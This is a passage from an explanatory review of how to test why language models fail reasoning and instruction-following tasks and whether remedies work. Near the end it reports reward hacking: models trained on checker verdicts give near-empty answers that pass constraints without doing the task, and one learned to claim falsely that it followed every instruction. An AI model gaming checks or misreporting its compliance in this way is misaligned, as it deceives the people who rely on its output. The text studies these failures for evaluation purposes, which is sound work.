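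If a developer has published the training text, as with OLMo, the tester can count how often a phrase appears in it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) is a tool for searching very large collections of text for exact phrases. For models with secret training data, a public collection such as C4 gives only a rough estimate of that count.

Counting phrases can also be misleading, because a model can learn a task better from some texts than from others. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues point out that rot-13 mostly appears on forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, while the other two appear in explanations of how ciphers work. GPT-4's training data may have had a mix of these sources different from C4's.

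The strongest test is to train a model on data with known frequencies and see whether its answers change with those frequencies. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) did this with small models and a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to problems. When 60% of the solutions followed the same false rule, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. This is direct evidence that frequency can change answers, but large models also go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which might weaken or reverse the effect.

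### Other explanations

A model may fail a changed question because it is harder than the original, even if it looks equally simple. But models are more likely to fail an edited riddle if they have memorised the original, and this link holds after accounting for how hard each riddle is. The link is therefore better evidence that training influences the answers than a low average score on edited riddles.

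A model may also fail a question because the wording is unclear. In one of TrapQA's everyday questions, a user has to report a toll error to payroll, which scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. The correct answer in the key is to give payroll a copy. But giving payroll the original also works if they scan it and hand it back. A wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence about the effect of training.

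The model may also have corrected what looked like the user's mistake. Someone who writes about collaborating "with otters" on a business project probably meant "others", and McCoy and colleagues accept that this kind of correction is often useful. To check for it, the tester can state that the message contains unusual words on purpose and that the model must decode every letter exactly. If the model then writes "otters", it was probably correcting an apparent mistake earlier, but if it still writes "others", that explanation is much less likely.

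## Explaining a failure by how the model reasons

Training may make a wrong answer likely, but another explanation is that the model goes wrong while reasoning from the prompt to the answer. Under this explanation, the model settles on a cue before it has processed the whole question, drops a constraint, or solves a familiar problem instead of the user's.

Both explanations can be true of the same failure. But if the fault arises during the reasoning, changing only the reasoning should change the answer. The easiest way to do this is to switch reasoning mode on or off, which fixes some failures and causes others.

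### Settling on an answer too early

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that models most often start building a solution before they have represented the problem. Successful reasoning more often begins by picking out the relevant features and constraints.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) show how training can produce this early commitment. They trained two small models to find a path through a network of linked points. The first step was a choice between two branches, and nothing at that point showed which led to the target. The training examples contained only the correct path, without the search needed to find it.

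As training went on, the models became more confident at the branch, until they were highly confident in wrong choices as well as right ones. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but their chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts eventually fell. When the examples instead traced the path backwards from the target, which removes the choice, both models became almost perfect. The task is artificial, but it shows how a model could learn to make the same wrong choice on every run.

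### Replacing the problem with a familiar one

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, argue that models trained for long reasoning are especially likely to override what the user wrote. Their test has 84 edited mathematics problems and 80 edited puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the usual puzzle.

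They sort such overrides into three classes:

- Interpretation overload: the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts between them.
- Input distrust: the model assumes that the prompt contains a mistake. Told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, one model took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- Partial instruction attention: the model uses only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent ones.

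Four of the compared models have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off. The table shows their accuracy in each setting. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Edited AIME, off → on | Edited MATH500, off → on | Edited puzzles, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
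| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |

Longer reasoning lowered every score, but by very different amounts. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so the table compares short and long reasoning.

The best evidence that the extra reasoning caused errors on the edited AIME problems is that accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% when Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens. The same limit lowered accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

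They also try to show that the models understood the changed conditions before overriding them. An LLM judge read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and decided whether they reflected the conditions. On the puzzles, reasoning raised the share of Qwen3 32B's responses that did so from 84% to 96%, but accuracy among those responses fell from 74% to 38%. This comparison is not entirely fair, because 15 paragraphs may cover all of a short response, including any correct solution, which is itself evidence of understanding, but only the beginning of a long one.

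The test also has the usual weaknesses of edited questions. Its 80 puzzles come from only ten concepts, and there are no human scores. The model o4-mini helped check that the edited mathematics problems were valid, yet it solved only 19% of those based on AIME. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, but people should still have validated these problems by solving them without the answer key.

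Later results do not support a general claim that reasoning makes models stubborn. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered well-known probability puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. The models without active reasoning did worst across the altered puzzles, but they were different models from the ones that reasoned, so this evidence is weak on its own. In TrapQA's better-controlled comparison, DeepSeek V3.2 made far fewer errors with reasoning on than off.

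The type of edit may explain the disagreement. A rabbit puzzle with infertile rabbits looks like a mistake, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to "correct" it. A TrapQA question looks normal but contains a fact the model has to check. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) fits this explanation. Models trained to reason corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without that training. But on two of the tests, planning and keeping track of the goal were about equally common in both groups.

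### Losing a constraint on the way

Reasoning could also make a model miss an instruction. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on IFEval and ComplexBench, which combines several dependent constraints. When told to reason step by step, all but one of the models did worse on IFEval, and all did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's constraint pass rate on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

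Built-in reasoning had much less effect. Turning it on changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. The large falls occurred when prompts told models to reason, so they are weak evidence about current reasoning modes.

To explain the falls, Li, Yu and colleagues measured attention. When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Let C be the tokens in the prompt that state a constraint, A the tokens of the final answer, and aⱼ(t) the weight on token j when the model writes token t. At each layer of the model:

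constraint attention = (1/|A|) × Σ_{t∈A} (1/|C|) × Σ_{j∈C} aⱼ(t)

This average was usually lower after step-by-step reasoning. But it would fall even if reasoning did no harm, because the same total attention is spread over more text. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 50-token prompt, each token would get 1/50 of it. After 500 tokens of reasoning, each would get 1/550. The reasoning may also restate the constraint, and the average excludes attention to that copy.

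The drop was larger when reasoning broke a constraint than when it helped to meet one, which is a more useful result. However, the published comparison covers Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, and shows only a correlation. Testing whether the constraint's position in the text matters would require an experiment that moves it.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, did something similar with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three program-checked constraints each. They let a model finish its reasoning, then repeated the constraints just before the answer. Qwen3 32B's task pass rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The higher pass rate supports the idea that constraints get lost, but it could also come from the emphasis that repetition adds. Repeating the constraints at the start of the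 reasoning would separate the two effects.

Fu and colleagues made a small model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and its constraint pass rate fell steadily. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance, but they only compared responses of different lengths, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the length directly.

### Does mathematical training make models less obedient?

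Fu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and measured how well they followed instructions before and after. The change was clearest in Qwen2.5 7B. Training on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 32.8%, but its task pass rate on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.6% (from 67 problems to 32). Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 42 problems to 33, which could easily be chance. The starting models already broke most instructions, so it is unclear how much a model that follows instructions better would lose.

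Rewarding the expected reasoning format as well as correct answers reduced the loss in performance. Qwen2.5 7B had a task pass rate of 10.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 14.5% with the format reward added. The loss therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards.

Across the 23 models they tested, those that followed the constraints better also tended to solve more of the problems when the constraints were removed, with a correlation of about 0.77. Qwen3 14B followed the constraints best and was one of the best at mathematics. These results do not fit their broader claim that models that reason better follow instructions less well.

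They also point out that some models rarely both solved a problem and obeyed its constraints, but chance would produce the same result. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, obeyed the constraints on 28% of problems and solved 32%, so it would do both on about 9% even if the two were unrelated.

### Which constraints reasoning helps with

Reasoning can help a model follow some constraints and hurt it on others, even when the average pass rate changes little. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the task pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Some prompts would probably switch between two runs even with the same setting, so a tester should also measure how often that happens.

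The study groups the constraints by how reasoning affected them:

- Reasoning helped with constraints that require counting or planning over the whole answer, such as the number of words or placeholders. The pass rate rose by 5.3 points.
- It hurt constraints on exact form, such as using no commas, writing only in capitals or ending with a given phrase. The pass rate fell by 8.5 points.
- It had no consistent effect on the rest, such as including keywords or writing valid JSON.

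Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results cannot confirm the grouping. Four models from another family, Hunyuan, provide a fairer test. Reasoning raised their scores on the planning group by 11 to 20 points and lowered their scores on the exact-form group by 5 to 10 points. The split therefore looks real, even though reasoning left these models' overall task pass rate unchanged or slightly higher.

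Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact form, since every extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. This comparison corrects only roughly for length, because it leaves out the cases in which reasoning changed the length most.

The written reasoning often discussed the rule that the answer broke. Senthil Kumar used a small text-matching model to score how closely the reasoning related to each constraint. For the planning group, this score had almost no correlation with whether the answer complied (r ≈ 0.02). The score was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a failure. It measures only whether the reasoning is on topic, not its quality, but the results still show that a tester cannot assume a model forgot a rule just because the answer breaks it.

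Other tests also suggest that the task matters more than whether reasoning is turned on. Reasoning clearly improved results on ComplexIF's program-checked conversations but had mixed effects on the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. On simple letter and string tasks, Larni and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with or without reasoning, while Qwen3.6 27B often did worse with it. Reasoning mode is a sensible first choice for counting, planning and checking facts against each other. It will probably help little with a strict format or a task the model already does almost perfectly, and testers have reason to check whether it makes results worse.

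### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A mistake in a model's written reasoning may not have caused its wrong answer, because the model might have given the same answer without that step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this on 16 models in March 2026, in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*.

The researchers asked each model to reason step by step and split its response into sentences. They then gave the model the question and its response with one sentence removed, and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. In a second test, the model saw the question with only one sentence of the response, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that led to the original answer. The table shows results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for solving school mathematics problems.

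| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok 4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

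Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three cases. Reasoning is "genuine" if it improves accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no single step matters much, and "decoration" if it doesn't improve accuracy and no single step matters much. Kimi K2.5's reasoning on mathematics problems is an example of scaffolding. The model solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned, but removing a sentence from its reasoning almost never changed its answer.

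A model may have used its reasoning even when necessity is low, meaning that removing a sentence from the reasoning rarely changes the answer. The remaining sentences may repeat the missing information or state the result. The model can also work out the answer again from the question. For example, a review that says "very, very slow" is clearly negative without an explanation.

They reply that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer for redundancy to explain a necessity of 0.1%. But by their own formula, the necessity for a model with k routes is at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes would be enough, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

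The high scores are doubtful too. With the full review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini returned its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about half the time. The program probably often failed to find an answer in the output and counted this as a change. A similar error had already occurred in the study, and correcting it raised Claude's measured accuracy at sorting news by topic from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

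The study also does not establish its main conclusion, that reinforcement learning makes reasoning genuine. It counts two DeepSeek R1 models as trained with reinforcement learning, but Fu and colleagues list both as trained only on worked examples. It also classifies Grok 4 partly by how it behaved in the test, which makes the argument circular. The safer conclusion is that many models keep their answer when one sentence is removed from their reasoning, so a mistake in the written reasoning is only a possible cause of a wrong answer and still needs testing.

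### Diagnosing a single failure

The tester starts by finding the first sentence of the reasoning that departs from the prompt. This shows which kind of fault to test for:

- If the reasoning never mentions the requirement, the model may have missed it or lacked the relevant fact. The tester asks for the fact in a new conversation.
- If the reasoning mentions the requirement and then changes it, the tester states in the prompt that the wording is intentional.
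- If the reasoning states the requirement correctly and the answer still breaks it, the fault lies in carrying it out. SaliTrap's models often failed in this way, continuing with plans whose flaws they had pointed out.

The tester then changes the suspect sentence. Suppose the prompt is the edited bat-and-ball puzzle, in which the bat costs $1.00 and the ball costs the rest. The model answers 5 cents, and its reasoning contains the sentence "The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball."

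With an openly available model, the tester can cut the reasoning off just before that sentence, insert "The bat costs $1.00" and let the model continue. The tester also has to remove everything after the mistake, because the later steps contain the wrong answer. As a control, the tester cuts at the same place, puts the original sentence back and lets the model continue. Each version needs about 20 runs.

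If the model answers 5 cents in 18 of 20 runs with the original sentence and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the sentence strongly affected the answer. If it answers 5 cents about equally often in both, the written mistake probably did not cause the error. A third version, which rewords a harmless sentence, shows whether any interruption changes the answer.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the way models read "some" and "or", uses a similar method. It inserts one fixed sentence about the speaker's intention, either at the start of the reasoning or just before it ends. Comparing the two positions helps show whether the sentence guides the reasoning or affects the answer mainly because it is close to it.

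Many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning or none at all. A tester can paste edited reasoning into a new prompt, but this tests how the model responds to supplied text, which may differ from how it reached its first answer. Telling the model how to reason is not a reliable substitute. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested openly available models and found that fewer than 25% of their reasoning texts followed instructions about the reasoning, such as its language or length.

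The amount of reasoning is also a poor guide to its quality. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Nemotron 7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one set of mathematics problems with rearranged text and solved none of them.

For these models, the tester can still compare reasoning settings, but switching reasoning off may not stop it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning when the prompt tells them not to. In its strictest setting, the tester starts the reply with "The answer is" and the model only completes it. A tester who cannot do this should at least check how much text comes before the answer when reasoning is supposed to be off. Switching reasoning off may also change the hidden text around the prompt, so where the developer allows it, comparing several limits on reasoning length is cleaner than comparing on with off.

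## Testing whether a remedy works

Editing one sentence of a model's reasoning can show what caused a single wrong answer, but a remedy should prevent similar errors on untried questions without causing new errors. The remedy may be a new prompt, a different reasoning setting or further training, and the same testing procedure works for all three.

### A procedure

1. Use fresh questions. The questions that exposed the failure, or that someone used while adjusting the remedy, will make it look better than it is.
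2. Use matched pairs, so that a remedy that only makes the model more cautious gains nothing overall.
3. Run the model with and without the remedy on the same questions, several times each and with the same settings.
4. Count the errors that the remedy introduces as well as those it removes.
5. Repeat the test inside the full prompt that users will get, including its length limits and formatting rules.

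For the fourth step, Wu and colleagues set out a simple identity:

change in score = share of questions rescued − share newly wrong

Suppose a new prompt corrects 14 wrong answers on a 100-question test but makes 6 right answers wrong. The score rises by 8 points, but an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.12, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If the prompt corrected 8 answers and spoiled none, the score would rise by the same 8 points, but p would be 0.008.

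Retesting only the questions the model failed is also a mistake. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, it will get about half of the failed ones right on a second try, even with no remedy.

### A structured prompt for the car-wash question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested whether a prompt could fix the car-wash error in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main remedy was STAR, a method for answering job-interview questions. The prompt told the model to state the Situation, the Task ("What needs to be accomplished?"), the Action and the Result. Jo ran each version of the system prompt 20 times, on a question that put the car wash 100 metres away.

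| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user helped much less than STAR, even though they included that her car was parked in the driveway. Jo attributes the difference to the Task line, which was mainly about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. This explanation is plausible, but the Task line might only reflect an answer the model was already likely to give. Inserting a fixed Task line and letting the model continue would test the explanation directly.

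The jump from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences could be. Jo attributes 10 percentage points to the user's details and 5 to the further background, which are differences of two answers and one. Even 17 and 20 correct answers do not differ significantly (p = 0.23). The 95% confidence interval for the 85% success rate runs from about 62% to 97%.

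The study also has no matched question where walking is the right answer, such as the gift-card errand. STAR may therefore have made the model more likely to recommend driving for any errand, without making it consider the car.

### The same method inside a longer prompt

Jo works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its system prompt also contained STAR but had grown to more than 60 lines. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) compared this prompt with the original ten-line one on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short prompt produced the right answer in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. The long prompt produced it in 0 of 20 runs with one candidate's profile and 6 of 20 with another's.

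The remedy never failed when used by itself, but it failed most of the time in the product. The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics" and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers. According to Jo, such instructions make the model state a conclusion before it has worked through STAR. In one separate trial, the answer opened with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

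The main results support this explanation only in part. With the second profile, five answers mentioned that the car had to be there but still did not pass, which fits the idea that the model gave its conclusion too early. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned this, so the problem was not just that correct reasoning came too late. The long prompt also gave the model the role of a job candidate answering an interviewer, which may have changed how it treated the question.

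Testing three more versions would make the cause clearer: the long prompt without "lead with specifics", the long prompt without STAR, and Sonnet 4.6 with no system prompt. The last is important because Jo concludes that the newer model made STAR more effective, raising its success rate from 85% to 100%, but Sonnet 4.6 might have answered the bare question correctly anyway.

The 100 correct answers in a row mean that the error rate with the short prompt is probably below 3%, but this estimate applies only to this question in this wording. Both studies tested only Claude models. The second study ran without reasoning mode because setting the temperature turned that mode off.

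### Prompting on matched pairs

Li and colleagues tested prompts on many more questions, the 100 matched pairs in their CORE-100 set. They put one of three instructions before each question: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps or resources. Four models answered each version seven times. The table shows the change in selectivity (S), which rises only if a model gets better at telling when the hidden requirement applies.

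| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Li and colleagues planned these twelve comparisons in advance. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level, at least one would look significant 46% of the time even if no prompt had any effect. The team therefore used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only the small gain for DeepSeek R1 remained significant (p = 0.038). The same prompt may have hurt GPT-OSS-120B, but that result was not significant after the correction.

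The edited questions can show unnecessary caution that the usual questions miss. Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the requirement applied, but made it choose the cautious action 4.9 points more often when the requirement was absent. A fourth prompt, outside the planned comparisons, was an instruction to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessary caution by 31 points and lowered its S from 0.84 to about 0.53, but barely changed its accuracy on the usual questions.

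The instruction to list conditions looked much better on HOB, the larger and less controlled test, where a model got credit for a question only if all ten of its answers were right. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was supposed to help with, Llama's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so its overall gain came from other questions.

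GPT-5.4 is harder to explain, because it improved by more than 10 points on HOB both with and without the requirement. One possible reason is that HOB let models answer freely, while CORE-100 told them to put their choice on the first line. On CORE-100, a model that does not reason beforehand would therefore choose before listing the conditions, much as Jo describes. DeepSeek R1, the only model that clearly benefited on CORE-100, does reason first, but so does GPT-OSS-120B, which did not benefit.

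### Prompting on impossible plans

Wu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with SaliTrap, whose plans all contain an impossible step. They tested two models on all 1,145 items, with three different instructions before the task. The table shows how often each model avoided the trap.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions suit the task, and stop if not | 57.4% | 42.5% |
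| Give a one-sentence verdict on whether the task is possible, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Read critically, because the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

The best instruction removed 43% of GLM-5.1's failures and 34% of DeepSeek's. These are large gains, but most of the failures remained, so Wu and colleagues' statement that prompting "substantially closes the gap" is too strong.

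The second instruction reduced GLM-5.1's share of hard fails, answers that never question the plan, from 27.1% to 0.2%, but the model avoided the trap on only 43.8% of items. In most of the rest, the answer probably identified the problem at some point and carried on, although the instruction was to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format led the model to give a verdict as a formality, which did not affect the rest of the answer.

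They also tried a hint on only the items where a model had noticed the trap but continued. With the hint, GLM-5.1 avoided 98.8% of these traps. Such items made up 44% of the test, so adding them to the 27% it had already avoided would give a score of about 70%. The three instructions are similar to the hint, but none came near that score on the full test. The hint may be better worded than the instructions, or the model may fail some items it previously got right. Running the full test with the hint would settle this.

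### Why the two studies disagree

SaliTrap has no workable plans as controls, and the warning about an impossible premise almost reveals the test's design. The reported gains therefore do not show how often the prompts would make a model reject a sensible request.

But the missing controls cannot explain everything. Even when the hidden requirement applied, none of the three planned prompts raised any model's accuracy on CORE-100 by more than 3.3 points. The models had less room to improve there, since they started between 87% and 100%, compared with 13% and 26% on SaliTrap. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 gained only 0.4 points overall, since it still missed about half of the questions in which an object had to be present.

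The tasks also differ, since CORE-100 asks for a choice between two actions, while SaliTrap requires the model to stop. GLM-5.1 often identified a trap but continued anyway, so permission to stop may have been what helped. The two prompting experiments had no models in common, which may also explain some of the disagreement. The SaliTrap results are a good reason to try adding a feasibility check to a prompt, but not to adopt one without testing it on ordinary requests.

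### Training on program-checked constraints

The programs that score instruction tests can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, trained models in this way. The usual reward is the share of constraints met:

r = (number of constraints met) / (number of constraints in the prompt)

Each training prompt combines an ordinary request with one to five constraints, taken from IFEval and a separate set made for training. The training data excludes IFBench's constraints, so a higher IFBench score after training shows that the model can follow types of constraints it wasn't trained on.

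In October 2026, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* repeated this training with five setups: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The training clearly succeeded by the usual measure, raising the average task pass rate on IFBench, with loose scoring, from 27.0% to 44.9%.

### Learning from failed attempts

Rewarding the share of constraints met gives the same reward to two answers that each meet two of three constraints, even if they break different ones. Rewarding only complete success avoids this problem, but then a weak model may learn nothing from a hard prompt. If it has a 5% chance of meeting every constraint on each attempt, all six of six attempts will fail 74% of the time.

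Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, propose a way around this. Suppose the prompt asks for three sentences about Lisbon with no commas, and the answer has three sentences but includes a comma. The method deletes the comma rule from the prompt and treats the answer as a success for the shortened prompt. It also keeps the original prompt and the failed answer in the training data, so the model can learn which instruction the answer failed to follow.

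The method generates six answers per prompt and reuses two failed ones. Early in training it favours varied answers, and later those that meet more of the constraints. The measure of variety adds up the model's uncertainty over every token, so it also tends to favour long answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that small models trained this way match leading models on tests of instruction following. They also ran three tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether the training had weakened other abilities, which is good practice. However, during both training and testing, they used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the constraints that code can't check. A model that had learned what this judge scores highly would look better than it was, so a second judge or human graders should check the results.

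### Passing the checker without doing the task

The October 2026 study also measured the quality of the answers. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked only to explain a topic, and language-model judges gave its answer 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this reply full credit, while the judges gave it 2.00. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure is for.

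Training with the program's verdicts made such answers more common. The average pass rate rose by 18 points, but average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. For Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Odd constraints make it harder to write a good answer, so some loss of quality is unavoidable. The most convincing evidence therefore comes from prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. Quality fell by 1.26 points on these prompts too, even though the original model had met the same constraints with better answers.

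To correct this, the researchers added a second signal to the reward, the per-token probability that the original model assigns to each answer when given the request without the constraints. An answer that ignores the request should be improbable. But rewarding this probability directly led Qwen3 1.7B to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its quality fell to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a middle range. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the new answer, ℓ₀ that of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and ℓ₁ that of its answer to the request alone. When ℓ₀ is at most ℓ₁, the reward is:

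- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.8 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. An answer that meets every constraint scores 1.1 if its ℓ is −1.2 and 1 if its ℓ is −3.0. It scores 0 if its ℓ is −0.4, because text that predictable is probably repetitive.

With CALIF, the average pass rate rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, and quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. The correction therefore removed more than half of the original gain in constraints met. This seems a good trade, because some of that gain came from answers of little use. On three tests with broader requirements, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the program's verdicts alone did so in 14 of them. All the models were small, and the method assumes that the original model already answers the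 request reasonably well.

### Rewards from a judge

Another way to protect quality is to base part of the reward on an LLM judge. In AdvancedIF, where the judge marked rubric items, the model learned to claim that it had followed every instruction. The October 2026 study instead gave a bonus to answers that a judge rated above average overall. With the stronger of two judges, Tülu 3 8B had a quality score of 5.43 and a pass rate of 26.9%, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% with CALIF. The judge bonus had an advantage on quality because it used the same grading prompt as the final test.

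Anyone testing a model trained by these methods should run each request with and without its constraints and compare the quality of the two answers, using a different judge from the one used in training. A sharp drop in answer length is an easily measured warning sign, and reading a few passing answers will show whether they still do the task.

### General improvement or a patch for one question

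A developer may train a model on a famous question, either deliberately or because the answer is now all over the web. The model then answers that question correctly without getting better at similar ones. Li and colleagues note that training on the viral car-wash question may have raised scores.

A lower score on a related question does not prove that a model has been patched. When Li and colleagues measured which answer each model favoured, Qwen3 8B was wrong on all six wordings of the car-wash question but right on four of six wordings of a question about replacing a flat tyre. GPT-OSS-120B was right on all six car-wash wordings and four of the six tyre wordings. Both models came out before the car-wash question spread, so the questions must differ in difficulty for each model.

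The tester therefore has to compare an older model with a newer one on several kinds of question. These results are invented:

| Questions | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous car-wash question | 5% | 98% | 90% |
| The same question reworded | 5% | 92% | 88% |
| New questions in which another object has to be present | 45% | 48% | 85% |
| The same new questions with the requirement removed | 88% | 87% | 86% |
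| Going to the car wash to buy a gift card | 95% | 40% | 93% |

Model A improved greatly on the famous question and its rewordings but hardly at all on the new questions, and it now recommends driving to buy a gift card, so its improvement is a patch. Testing only with rewordings would not have revealed this. Model B improved on the new questions too, without becoming too cautious, so its improvement is general, at least for this type of requirement.

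The new questions should keep the requirement but change the setting. For example, the tester could ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby weighbridge to have a trailer weighed, and pair this with a question about going there to collect the weight certificate. The tester should write the questions after the newer model's release and keep them private. Running about 30 different questions a few times each will show more than running one question hundreds of times.

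The same comparison works for prompts and for other kinds of failure. A prompt that mentions vehicles or destinations may correct the answer to the car-wash question but not to a question about a closed shop. For letter counting, the new items would be uncommon words with repeated letters. For edited riddles, they would use a second edit that nobody has published.
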